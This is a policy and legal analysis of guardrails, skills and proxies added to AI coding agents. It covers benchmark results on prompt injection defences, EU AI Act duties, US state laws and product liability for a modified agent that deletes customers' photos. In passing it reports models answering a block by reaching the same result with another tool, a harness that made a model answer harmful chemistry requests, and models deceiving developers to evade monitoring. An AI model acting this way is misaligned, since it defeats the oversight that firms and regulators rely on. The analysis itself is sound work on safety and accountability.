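| LeanGuard, seven kinds of work | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| LeanGuard, telecom only | 55.1% → 2.4% | About 75% in both cases |

LeanGuard's read-only rules did not hinder ordinary work in telecom, which rarely required changes, but they made much of the agent's other work impossible. Attacks therefore succeeded less often overall partly because the agent could do very little. A firm that let the agent make legitimate changes would get more work done, but would probably lose some of the protection.

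An older result suggests that limiting an agent's tools in advance can work better than screening everything it reads. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalysed AgentDojo tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With a prompt injection classifier, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 67.1% to 42.1%. When a model selected the tools relevant to each task before the agent started, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time and the agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks.

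Some guardrails have little effect on ordinary work. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), a combined measure of useful work was 50.0% without Meta's LlamaFirewall and 48.5% with it, a difference within the margin of error. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a simulated robot completed 64.8% of safe tasks without a guardrail and 63.8% with AgentSpec, a rule-based guardrail.

Han found that models often responded to a block by trying to reach the same result with a different tool. A guardrail that covers one tool but leaves an equivalent one open may therefore only delay the harm, even though the firm's logs would record a successful block.

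Some agents repeat a blocked request. In the LeanGuard study, one small model made 271 blocked calls while attempting 141 distinct actions. When LeanGuard explained which rule the call had failed and suggested a remedy, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across all five models, agents later completed 9.1% of blocked actions legitimately when given explanations, up from 5.5% without them. StepGuard doesn't reveal its reasoning when it blocks a call, which gives an attacker less information but may make it harder for an honest agent to correct a mistake.

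People who see too many false alarms may approve every flagged action or turn the guardrail off. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. If the firm's staff approved flagged actions at that rate, regardless of content, they would stop fewer than one of the nine real attacks in the earlier example, on average. The experiments above used simulated tasks, so they don't show how often real users turn guardrails off.

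A guardrail may also give a firm false confidence, leading it to allow its agent more freedom. In *TACT-Bench*, Tool-Guard reduced the share of attacked conversations with unauthorised actions from 17.3% to 8.4%. If a firm then let its agent handle three times as many conversations, and attacks rose in proportion, it would suffer about 46% more unauthorised actions than before it installed the guardrail. The firm might still decide that the extra business was worth it, but it would be wrong to call the new arrangement safer.

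### Rules that only the customer can write

The best reason to add a guardrail is that the firm deploying the agent has information the developer lacks. In *TACT-Bench*, the shop could issue new store credit only if the customer's record contained a matching approval. OpenAI and Anthropic can train a model to follow that policy, but they have no access to the shop's approvals. Tool-Guard could check the record directly, and the firm can run such checks on its own machines without sending private data to another supplier.

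Companies also use agents for different purposes. Uber's guardrail, described in *Persona Guardrail* (2026), checks for both attacks and requests outside the agent's area of work. A developer could not build a general filter for such off-topic requests, because a request that is off-topic for one company's agent may be central to the work of another's.

General filters can also miss harm in specialised fields. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that OpenAI's moderation filter blocked only 46% of harmful medical queries, though it raised almost no false alarms. A hospital has good reason to add its own checks, but this result doesn't show that they would catch the queries the filter missed.

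Fixed limits on actions are especially valuable because they don't depend on the model's judgement. The firm could cap payments at $500 or make its production database read-only, and either limit would still apply after the developer updated the model or the proxy switched to another one. SkillGuard's manifests do something similar for individual skills. Instructions are a weaker substitute. In *GuardianAgentBench*, extra safety instructions raised Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, while the guardrail raised it by 5.7.

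Fixed limits take work to write and maintain, so it makes sense to start with the few actions that could do the most damage. Well-chosen rules needn't interrupt the agent often. Tool-Guard blocked 7.1% of the calls it checked, and the agent still reached the correct outcome in 91.7% of the conversations with a blocked call.

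## Who carries the regulatory duties once an add-on changes the system?

The firm can base a guardrail on facts that no developer has, such as its own payment limits, but the law rarely requires it to test the resulting agent. In the European Union, a firm's duties depend mainly on what it uses the agent for, and an add-on to an ordinary coding agent creates almost none. American state laws on the most capable models impose duties on those models' developers.

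### Providers and deployers in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives different duties to providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as one that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. OpenAI is therefore the provider of Codex, and a firm whose programmers use Codex is a deployer. If the firm built its own agent around OpenAI's model and gave it a new name, the firm would be the agent's provider, and OpenAI would remain the model's provider.

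Most of the Act's demanding requirements apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or because its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring, education and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. A deployer mainly has to follow the provider's instructions, oversee the system and report problems.

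These requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
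| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the new date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor could therefore keep selling an unchanged hiring tool to private companies, but might have to meet every requirement if it built in a guardrail that significantly changed the design. This could discourage some vendors from adding protections.

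Ordinary software development isn't on the list of sensitive uses, but a general-purpose agent might count as high-risk because of how its provider advertises it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, a system presented by its provider as suitable for almost anything counts as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent ranking job applicants. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

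### When an add-on is a substantial modification

Suppose the firm also buys a high-risk system that ranks job applicants, and adds a skill, a proxy and a guardrail to it. Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in the original conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

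A skill that makes the system rate existing staff for promotion would probably qualify, because it adds a new purpose. A proxy that only counts tokens probably wouldn't, but one that switches to another company's model during an outage could qualify by making the rankings less accurate, unless the provider had assessed both models.

The guardrail is harder to classify. The Act's definition covers changes that "affect" compliance, which could include improvements. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that the concept comes from older EU product rules. The official guide to those rules treats a change as substantial if, among other things, it creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. On that reading, a guardrail that only makes the system safer would not be a substantial modification. But a guardrail can also remove text that another safeguard needs, so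 the firm would have to test the whole system to know whether the guardrail had made it safer.

Schnurr wants the Commission's guidance to list changes that may alter a system's risk, including new external tools, agent harnesses, revised system prompts and replacement guardrails. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the research series. The proposal has no legal force, but it is consistent with the experiments in which a new harness greatly changed how often a model caused harm.

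The provider can also influence who carries the duties by how broadly it first assesses the system. If it assessed the hiring system with several common proxies, customers could install any of them without making an unforeseen change. A narrow assessment is less work for the provider but leaves more for customers. When a substantial modification does require a new assessment, the older product guide allows a company to reuse test results for anything the change doesn't affect. The company still has to show which parts are unaffected, which is difficult when a skill could influence every answer.

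Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The maker of the scoring system releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the alarm system now receives scores unlike those in its own tests and may perform worse. Nobody has changed the alarm system, so its supplier may not realise that it needs reassessing. A firm with several add-ons could have the same problem whenever one supplier releases an update.

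Some guardrails could be high-risk systems themselves. The Omnibus's definition of a safety component includes components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A classifier that stops a surgical robot from making dangerous movements would fit this definition, and would be high-risk if the robot needed an outside safety assessment. Fixed rules that did the same job might fall outside the AI Act, because the Act's definition of an AI system excludes much conventional software.

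### What the old and new providers owe

The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways for another company to become the provider of a high-risk system. The company can put its own name on the system, make a substantial modification that leaves the system high-risk, or change the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system.

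For example, a firm might install a skill for ranking CVs in its coding agent and use it to shortlist applicants. If the developer had not classified the agent as high-risk, the firm would become the provider of a high-risk system and, from December 2027, would need to carry out its own conformity assessment. Article 25 is less clear about a skill author who sells a CV-ranking skill, because either the author or the firm that installs it might have changed the agent's purpose. In May the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

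Splitting the work between components may not avoid these duties. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a preparatory task, such as organising information for a person who will make the decision. But according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft removes this exemption if the system is part of a larger one, such as an agent, whose combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. A skill that only summarised CVs could therefore lose the exemption if the agent used the summaries to rank applicants. Arthur Cox, another law firm, also reports that under the draft, complex and agentic systems are assessed as a whole.

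The original provider still has to help the new one. Since the Omnibus, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. These are among the things an integrator most needs when working out how its add-ons have changed the developer's results.

However, a developer doesn't owe this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Developers have a second reason to exclude high-risk uses, because under the draft guidelines on classification, a clear and consistent exclusion can also keep a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk category. If the firm ignored the exclusion, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have no right to the developer's help under this rule.

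The new provider also needs a written agreement with each company that supplies a tool, service or component for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This requirement would cover a commercial proxy maker and a guardrail vendor. It also covers suppliers of AI models, and it appears to apply even though the developer excludes high-risk uses. The firm might therefore still be entitled to some help from the developer, if it could persuade the developer to sign.

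Suppliers that release a component to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. This spares volunteers from negotiating with every company that uses their work. It also means that a developer who publishes a skill on a marketplace under such a licence owes no information to the companies that use it, even if the skill can run any command on their machines.

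The Omnibus added fines for breaking the rules on cooperation and written agreements. For large companies the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### A training threshold for add-ons that train nothing

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever the customer uses the model for. The developer must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which count as posing "systemic risk" under the Act, must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

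Someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission uses the computing power spent on the modification. The modifier becomes a provider if

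training compute for the modification > ⅓ × training compute for the original model

If a developer trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that fine-tuned it would meet the test only if it used more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the Act's threshold for systemic-risk models, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The cutoff is much lower for less capable models.

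The European Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present, and its *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. When a modification does meet the test, the new provider's documentation has to cover only that modification.

A skill, proxy or guardrail that involves no training scores zero on this test, however much it changes behaviour. The DrugAgent harness, for example, made GPT-5.2 far more likely to answer harmful chemistry requests without training the model further.

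There are good reasons to leave add-ons out of this rule. An add-on changes the system around the model but not the model itself, and a skill author would have no training data to summarise. Leaving them out fits less well with one of the Commission's reasons for the rule, which is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a large modification will change the systemic risk. Developers can't foresee the effect of every add-on either, but the model rules don't make an add-on's maker responsible for that effect, so the original developer's duties continue as before.

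### What the Code of Practice requires developers to test

The developer's duties can extend to add-ons it knows about. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these developers since 2 August 2026.

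Under the Code's safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models must test them in conditions that match their expected use, for instance with equivalent harnesses and tools. Expected use includes the integrations the developer is planning or considering for the model. It also includes integrations the developer knows are used with similar models, unless it can rule out similar use of its own. The tests must also match the skill of the attackers the developer is worried about, which may mean building a custom harness.

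This is the closest these rules come to requiring tests of third-party add-ons. A developer that knows many customers run its agent through a particular proxy would struggle to justify testing the agent without one, but it would have no reason to test a skill that one firm wrote for its own staff.

The chapter also requires developers to update their assessment when changes to a model's tools or integrations undermine their argument that the risk is acceptable. It asks developers to make it easier for companies further down the supply chain to report serious incidents. Both measures could give developers useful information about add-ons, but neither obliges the firm to provide any.

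The chapter covers only systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. If the firm's test-repair skill makes the agent more likely to delete a customer database, the Code probably doesn't require the developer to test for that.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not cover a firm that installs add-ons or the developer of a model trained with less computing power, however capable the model is.

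SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, use outside assessors, protect the model from theft and respond to incidents. It must also explain how they decide when their changes to a model require a new public report. It doesn't have to describe what happens when customers change the harness, though a developer could choose to cover this.

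A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also behave in certain ways in that incident, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count if the model did not materially contribute to it.

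Whether the developer has to report a failure involving an add-on therefore depends on the harm and on the model's part in it:

- A skill leads the agent to delete records worth $50 million. Nobody has to report this under SB 53, because the loss is far too small.
- A malicious proxy replaces the model's tool calls and causes $2 billion in damage. The developer could argue that the model didn't materially contribute, because the harmful commands came from the proxy.
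- A plugin helps the agent carry out an unsupervised cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage. The developer would probably have to report this, because the model took part in the attack.

SB 53 also covers some incidents that cause no harm. A developer must report when its model deceives it to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer would have to report this even if an add-on contributed to the behaviour.

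Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The firm has no duty to tell the developer or the state, though California accepts reports from the public. This is a serious weakness for incidents involving add-ons, because often only the firm will know which add-ons were running.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows a similar approach. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A shorter deadline speeds up reporting only after the developer has learned of the incident.

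Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits could give customers better evidence that a developer follows its framework. But they examine developers, so they may not cover a customer's own proxy or skills.

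The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader than California's definition of a catastrophic risk. It includes any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or to serious harm to someone's health or to property. A failure caused by an add-on could meet that definition without reaching California's thresholds of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, but they too depend on someone telling them what happened.

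### Duties that nobody holds

The table shows how the AI Act applies to two uses of the same modified agent. The last column assumes that the firm has become the provider of a high-risk system and that the 2027 rules are in force.

| Task | Ordinary coding agent | Agent that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model's systemic risks | Model's developer | Model's developer |
| Test the agent with its add-ons installed | No specific duty | The firm |
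| Explain the original agent's known failure modes | No specific duty | Agent's original provider, unless it excluded high-risk uses |
| Supply information about an add-on | No specific duty | The add-on's supplier, unless the add-on is free and open-source |
| Tell the developer which add-ons are in use | No specific duty | No specific duty |

For the coding agent, the firm must still obey the AI Act's prohibitions and help its staff understand AI. Other laws may add duties, for example if the agent handles personal data. But the AI Act doesn't require anyone to check whether the skill, proxy and guardrail work safely together.

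The EU deliberately reserved the heaviest duties for the uses most likely to harm people. A small company would struggle to carry out a conformity assessment every time a programmer installed a skill. But a coding agent can do a great deal of damage through the systems it can reach, even though writing software isn't a listed use. A firm that gives its agent access to production servers increases the risk without changing the agent's legal category.

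Agents that choose their own steps create another gap. Schnurr considers a general-purpose agent with access to a company's internal systems that starts contributing to a high-risk task nobody assigned it. For instance, a firm might ask the agent to organise its personnel files, and the agent might decide to rank the job applicants it finds there. Article 25 applies when someone changes a system's intended purpose, but it is hard to say who has done so here. An add-on could make this more likely by giving the agent access to more of the company's data.

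Supervision is divided as well. If one company makes both the model and the agent, as OpenAI does with Codex, the Commission's AI Office normally supervises both. Under the Omnibus, national authorities continue to supervise customers outside that company. The AI Office might therefore examine the original agent while a national authority examines the firm's use of it. The two would need to share information to understand how the add-ons had affected the agent.

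### Should the developer or the integrator do the testing?

Only developers can run, or let others run, some of the most informative tests. SecureBio, for instance, could test GPT-6.2 Astra without its classifiers only because OpenAI had supplied a special version. Developers can also retrain a model that fails, and one developer's test of a popular proxy could save a thousand customers from running their own.

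Only the integrator knows the final configuration. The developer can't see the integrator's private skills, its approval rules or all the systems its agent can reach, and the integrator could change any of them at any time. If the law held developers responsible for every configuration, they might block third-party add-ons, including guardrails that would make some customers safer.

The disagreement is largely about how well tests of common configurations predict the behaviour of unusual ones. If most add-ons had small and similar effects on every model, the developer could test a few and publish an allowance for the rest. Gringras's averages for two of the three harnesses give this some support. But GLM-5.3 caused harm far more often in one harness than in another, and no allowance based on an average would have covered that difference. At least for agents that can do serious damage, someone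 needs to test the configuration the customer will use.

Article 25 divides the work reasonably, because the company that changes a high-risk system must assess it and the original provider must supply documents and access for testing. The firm's coding agent falls outside this arrangement, so the firm can test it voluntarily, but only with whatever information and access its suppliers choose to provide.

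## Who is liable when a modified agent causes harm?

The AI Act doesn't require the firm to test its coding agent with the add-ons installed, but someone has to bear the loss if the agent does damage. Suppose the firm runs an app that stores family photos, and the agent permanently deletes several thousand customers' photos, along with the firm's own sales records, and there are no backups.

The firm's claims against its suppliers depend mainly on its contracts with them, and it would recover little under OpenAI's or Anthropic's published terms. The customers never signed those contracts, so their claims against the suppliers depend on product liability and negligence law.

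### What the developers' contracts cover

Both developers give business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost if an outsider sues them, but only for intellectual property claims. Either indemnity could help if another software company sued the firm because the agent had copied that company's code, but neither would cover a lawsuit by the firm's own customers over deleted photos.

Add-ons can weaken even this narrow protection. The table compares OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and general business agreement with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*.

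| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What if the customer combines the service with other companies' products? | The indemnity for outputs doesn't apply if the customer used the output in such a combination | The indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from the combination |
| What if the customer disables a safety feature? | The indemnity for outputs doesn't apply if the customer disabled, ignored or didn't use a relevant feature | Not a listed exclusion, though a breach of the agreement is |
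| Which outside claims must the customer cover? | Those related to its inputs, its outputs, its own applications or a breach of the agreement | Those related to its inputs and data, or to use that breaks certain rules |
| What is the most either side can usually recover? | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months | The same |

OpenAI's exclusion for combinations is broader than Anthropic's, which applies only if the add-on is related to the claim. Read literally, OpenAI's wording could exclude any code that the firm uses alongside another company's software, which is nearly all code. A court might read it more narrowly.

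The entries on OpenAI's general agreement come from the May 2025 version. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, the version dated 1 January 2026 still has the 12-month cap and the intellectual property indemnity.

If the firm had paid a developer $200,000 over the past year and lost $5 million, the cap would limit its recovery to 4% of the loss. The firm might recover less, because both contracts exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and Anthropic's also lists lost data. The firm would also need a valid claim. Anthropic provides its services "as is", while OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects.

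OpenAI's promise might give its published safety claims some legal force. In a version of the agreement for US government customers, OpenAI defines documentation to include any such material it makes public. A customer could argue that this covers a system card. But a system card mostly reports past test results, which is different from promising how a customer's own configuration will perform.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI takes responsibility for other companies' add-ons. In its terms, Anthropic excludes responsibility for third-party features that customers choose to use through its services. In its terms for apps that connect ChatGPT to outside services, OpenAI warns that it has not verified third-party apps and that customers use them at their own risk. For dots and related features, OpenAI makes customers responsible for the agent's actions, for setting suitable limits, and for overseeing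 its work.

Customers may also have to pay the developer. If the photo owners sued OpenAI over a command its model had written, OpenAI could ask the firm to cover the claim, because the command was one of the firm's outputs. The 12-month cap doesn't apply to this indemnity or to Anthropic's, which is narrower.

Large buyers can negotiate better terms. The US government's version of OpenAI's agreement removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI and lifts the cap on OpenAI's liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Customers get less protection when they use unfinished features. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic offers no indemnity for beta services and caps its liability for them at $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower.

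### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification, including one made through a software update, can make an older product count as new.

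Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

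Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the owner uses it only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless someone uses the data for work |
| Purely financial loss, breach of privacy or discrimination | Not by themselves |

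The firm therefore can't claim for its sales records under the Directive, but the photo owners probably can claim for their photos. A defendant might argue that the firm was using the photos for work by storing them, but that reading would leave almost everyone who uses cloud storage unprotected. The owners could recover the cost of restoring the files, but compensation for sentimental value depends on national law, so many might receive very little.

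The Directive makes it easier to bring a claim against several suppliers at once. If the firm's agent, skill, proxy and guardrail all played a part, the photo owners probably couldn't work out which one failed. Once they show their claim is plausible, a court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, they need to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. The court must then presume what they can't prove, although the defendant can rebut the presumption.

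If several suppliers are liable, the owners can collect the full amount from any of them, and that supplier can then pursue the others. A manufacturer can't use someone else's contribution to the harm, or a contract, to reduce what it owes the owners. OpenAI's 12-month cap is therefore no defence against a photo owner's claim under the Directive. But the Directive protects the injured person, not the firm, so OpenAI might still try to recover the money through the firm's indemnity.

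National laws will differ slightly. In September, Baird (2026) found that most member states were staying close to the Directive's text, but that differences were emerging over defences and when proof counts as excessively difficult. Denmark also proposes to keep stricter rules for distributors, who would have to prove they didn't make a defective product dangerous.

### Is a developer responsible for its own plugin marketplace?

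Under the Directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective component, even one made by another company, if the component was added within the manufacturer's control, which includes additions it authorised or consented to. According to the recitals, which explain how to interpret the Directive's rules, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making it technically possible to connect a component, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component. A developer whose agent can load skills is therefore not automatically responsible for a skill from an unrelated marketplace, even if the developer's documentation explains how to install one.

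A developer consents to a component when it presents the component as part of its product. In an example from the European Union, a manufacturer presents a smart television as including a video app, but the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. If the app is defective, the television manufacturer is liable alongside the app's maker. A developer that advertises a coding agent with a particular security plugin could likewise be liable if the plugin is defective.

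Anthropic's plugin directory falls between these examples. Anthropic checks each new version of a plugin, which goes further than recommending a brand. A claimant could argue that by publishing a plugin, Anthropic authorises customers to connect it to Claude Code. Anthropic could reply that it presents the plugins as other people's products and doesn't vouch for them. It also tells users to check the privacy policy of each outside service they connect. The recitals don't settle which argument is stronger.

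This uncertainty could discourage checks that make customers safer. A developer that reviews plugins carefully is more likely to appear to have authorised them than one that lets anyone publish anything. But the careful developer should also be liable for fewer defective plugins, and refusing to review them wouldn't remove all of its legal risk. A court deciding whether an agent is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A developer can foresee that customers will install skills, so an agent that lets any skill delete files without warning might itself be defective.

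An independent marketplace faces less risk of liability. An online platform can be liable in the same way as a distributor, but only if it leads an average consumer to believe that it or a trader under its control is supplying the product. Even then, it can avoid liability by naming a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request, though this might be difficult for a marketplace that doesn't know who wrote its add-ons.

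### When the firm becomes the manufacturer

A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. Product safety law may define which modifications are substantial, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems. If no such rule applies, the modification must meet both of these conditions:

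- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

A skill that helps a coding agent repair tests probably does not meet the first condition, because people buy coding agents to repair tests. A skill that lets the agent control factory machinery could easily meet both conditions. A guardrail that only reduces risk does not meet the second condition.

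The firm has a defence if it can prove that the harm came from a part of the product its modification didn't affect. If the firm had replaced a car's brakes and a faulty battery later set the car on fire, this would be fairly easy to prove. It would be much harder if the firm had installed a skill, because the skill's instructions are in the same context as everything else the model reads.

The original manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the product probably wasn't defective when it went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect was caused by software it still controls, including its own updates. If OpenAI changed the model behind the agent and the new version began deleting photos, OpenAI couldn't rely on the original having been safe. The manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge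 available, although member states may restrict it. This defence gets weaker as researchers publish more evidence of how harnesses and skills change an agent's behaviour.

### California's AB 316 and other American rules

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. So neither the developer nor the firm could defend itself by saying that the agent had decided on its own to delete the photos.

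The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The photo owners would still need to prove negligence, a defect or another ground for their claim. Defendants can argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else was partly at fault. Most of the dispute in a case about a modified agent would probably be over these points.

Under ordinary American law, a component's maker is generally liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product's design and that integration made the product dangerous. The maker of a sound, general-purpose component usually isn't liable for another company's poor design. A developer could argue that its model was such a component if a firm had called the model from the firm's own harness. That argument would be harder to make if the firm had bought the developer's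 complete coding agent. A guardrail vendor whose engineers set up the guardrail for the firm would be more exposed to liability than one that only sold a download.

A product's original maker can still be liable for harm after someone else modifies it. In California, a modification is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and the modification should therefore be treated as the sole cause of the harm. A developer that publishes instructions for adding plugins and hooks would struggle to argue that they were unforeseeable. It could still argue that the firm or the plugin's author should bear part of the loss.

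The photo owners might have to sue for negligence rather than product liability, because American courts don't always treat software as a product. The firm would mostly have to rely on its contracts to recover its own financial losses, since businesses generally can't recover these through product liability claims.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a proposed federal law under which a company that substantially modified an AI product, or intentionally misused it, would face the same liability as a developer. Claims could cover financial and reputational harm as well as injury and property damage, a broader list than the EU's. If both the developer and the company using the AI had contributed to the harm, an injured person could recover the full amount from either.

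The bill would also bar enforcement of contract terms that waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* similarly describes a federal bill that would let individuals sue, make developers and the companies using their systems share liability, and weaken developers' contractual waivers. Such rules would help the firm if they also applied to contracts between businesses, but could harm it if installing an add-on counted as a substantial modification.

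### If the skill deletes the photos

Suppose the test-repair skill includes a script for clearing old test data, and a mistake makes it delete real photos. If the author sold the skill in the EU, the photo owners could claim compensation from the author as the manufacturer of defective software. If the author released it as free, open-source software outside any business activity, the Directive wouldn't apply to the author. A company that built the skill into a commercial product could still be liable for the skill's defects.

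Liability is less clear if the skill contains only written instructions, because the Directive doesn't treat information, such as the contents of an e-book, as a product. An instruction to "remove any data the tests no longer need" looks like information to a person, but an agent carries it out much as a computer runs a program. Courts will have to decide whether such instructions are more like information or software. If they choose information, someone who writes a badly worded skill might escape the product liability they would face for a badly written script.

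The firm is the photo owners' most obvious target, especially if the author is exempt or impossible to find. They could sue it for breach of contract, or for negligence in giving the agent access to the only copy of their photos. The firm may also be liable under the Directive as the manufacturer of the photo app. All of these claims can succeed even if the firm hasn't become the agent's manufacturer.

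The developer's position depends on what its agent did when it loaded the skill. If the firm had approved the script in advance, the developer could reasonably argue that the agent worked as designed. If the agent had presented the script as read-only and then let it delete thousands of files, the owners would have a good argument that the agent was also defective.

### If the guardrail misses the command

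Now suppose the skill is harmless but the model misunderstands a request and issues the deletion command itself. The guardrail checks the command and approves it.

Under the Directive, a court deciding whether a protective product is defective has to consider its failure to prevent the damage. The European Union compares such products to smoke alarms. A single miss doesn't automatically make a guardrail defective, because the public isn't entitled to expect perfection. A vendor that advertises protection against destructive commands would have trouble explaining why its product approved an obvious one, but if the product only screens chat messages for abuse, the vendor could fairly say that it never offered to check file deletions.

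Publishing an error rate would help show what buyers should expect from a guardrail, but it wouldn't be a complete defence. Under the Directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product acceptable. A 10% miss rate could be reasonable for subtle attacks but indefensible for plain requests to erase a disk.

The developer can't avoid its own liability by blaming the guardrail. If both products were defective and the photo owners lost €300,000, the owners could collect the whole amount from the developer, which could then try to recover a share from the vendor. The firm's claim for its lost sales records depends mainly on its contracts. If the firm lost records worth €1 million, paid the vendor €20,000 a year and had agreed to cap the vendor's liability at one year's fees, it would recover at most 2% of its loss from the vendor.

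### If the guardrail switches off another protection

Suppose the guardrail deletes text that looks like a hostile command. It removes both the user's instruction never to touch the photo store and the field that turns on the developer's server-side review of the agent's actions. The agent then deletes the photos.

The case against the vendor is stronger here because its product removed protections the agent would otherwise have had. The firm might also have become the agent's manufacturer. The guardrail increased the risk, so the parties would dispute whether it also changed the agent's performance in a way the developer hadn't foreseen.

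The developer could argue that its agent was safe when sold and that a component outside its control made it unsafe. This argument should succeed if the guardrail did something unusual. It would be less convincing if many popular guardrails removed the same field and the agent continued without its review. Claude Code's fallback to its own classifier requests is therefore useful legally as well as technically.

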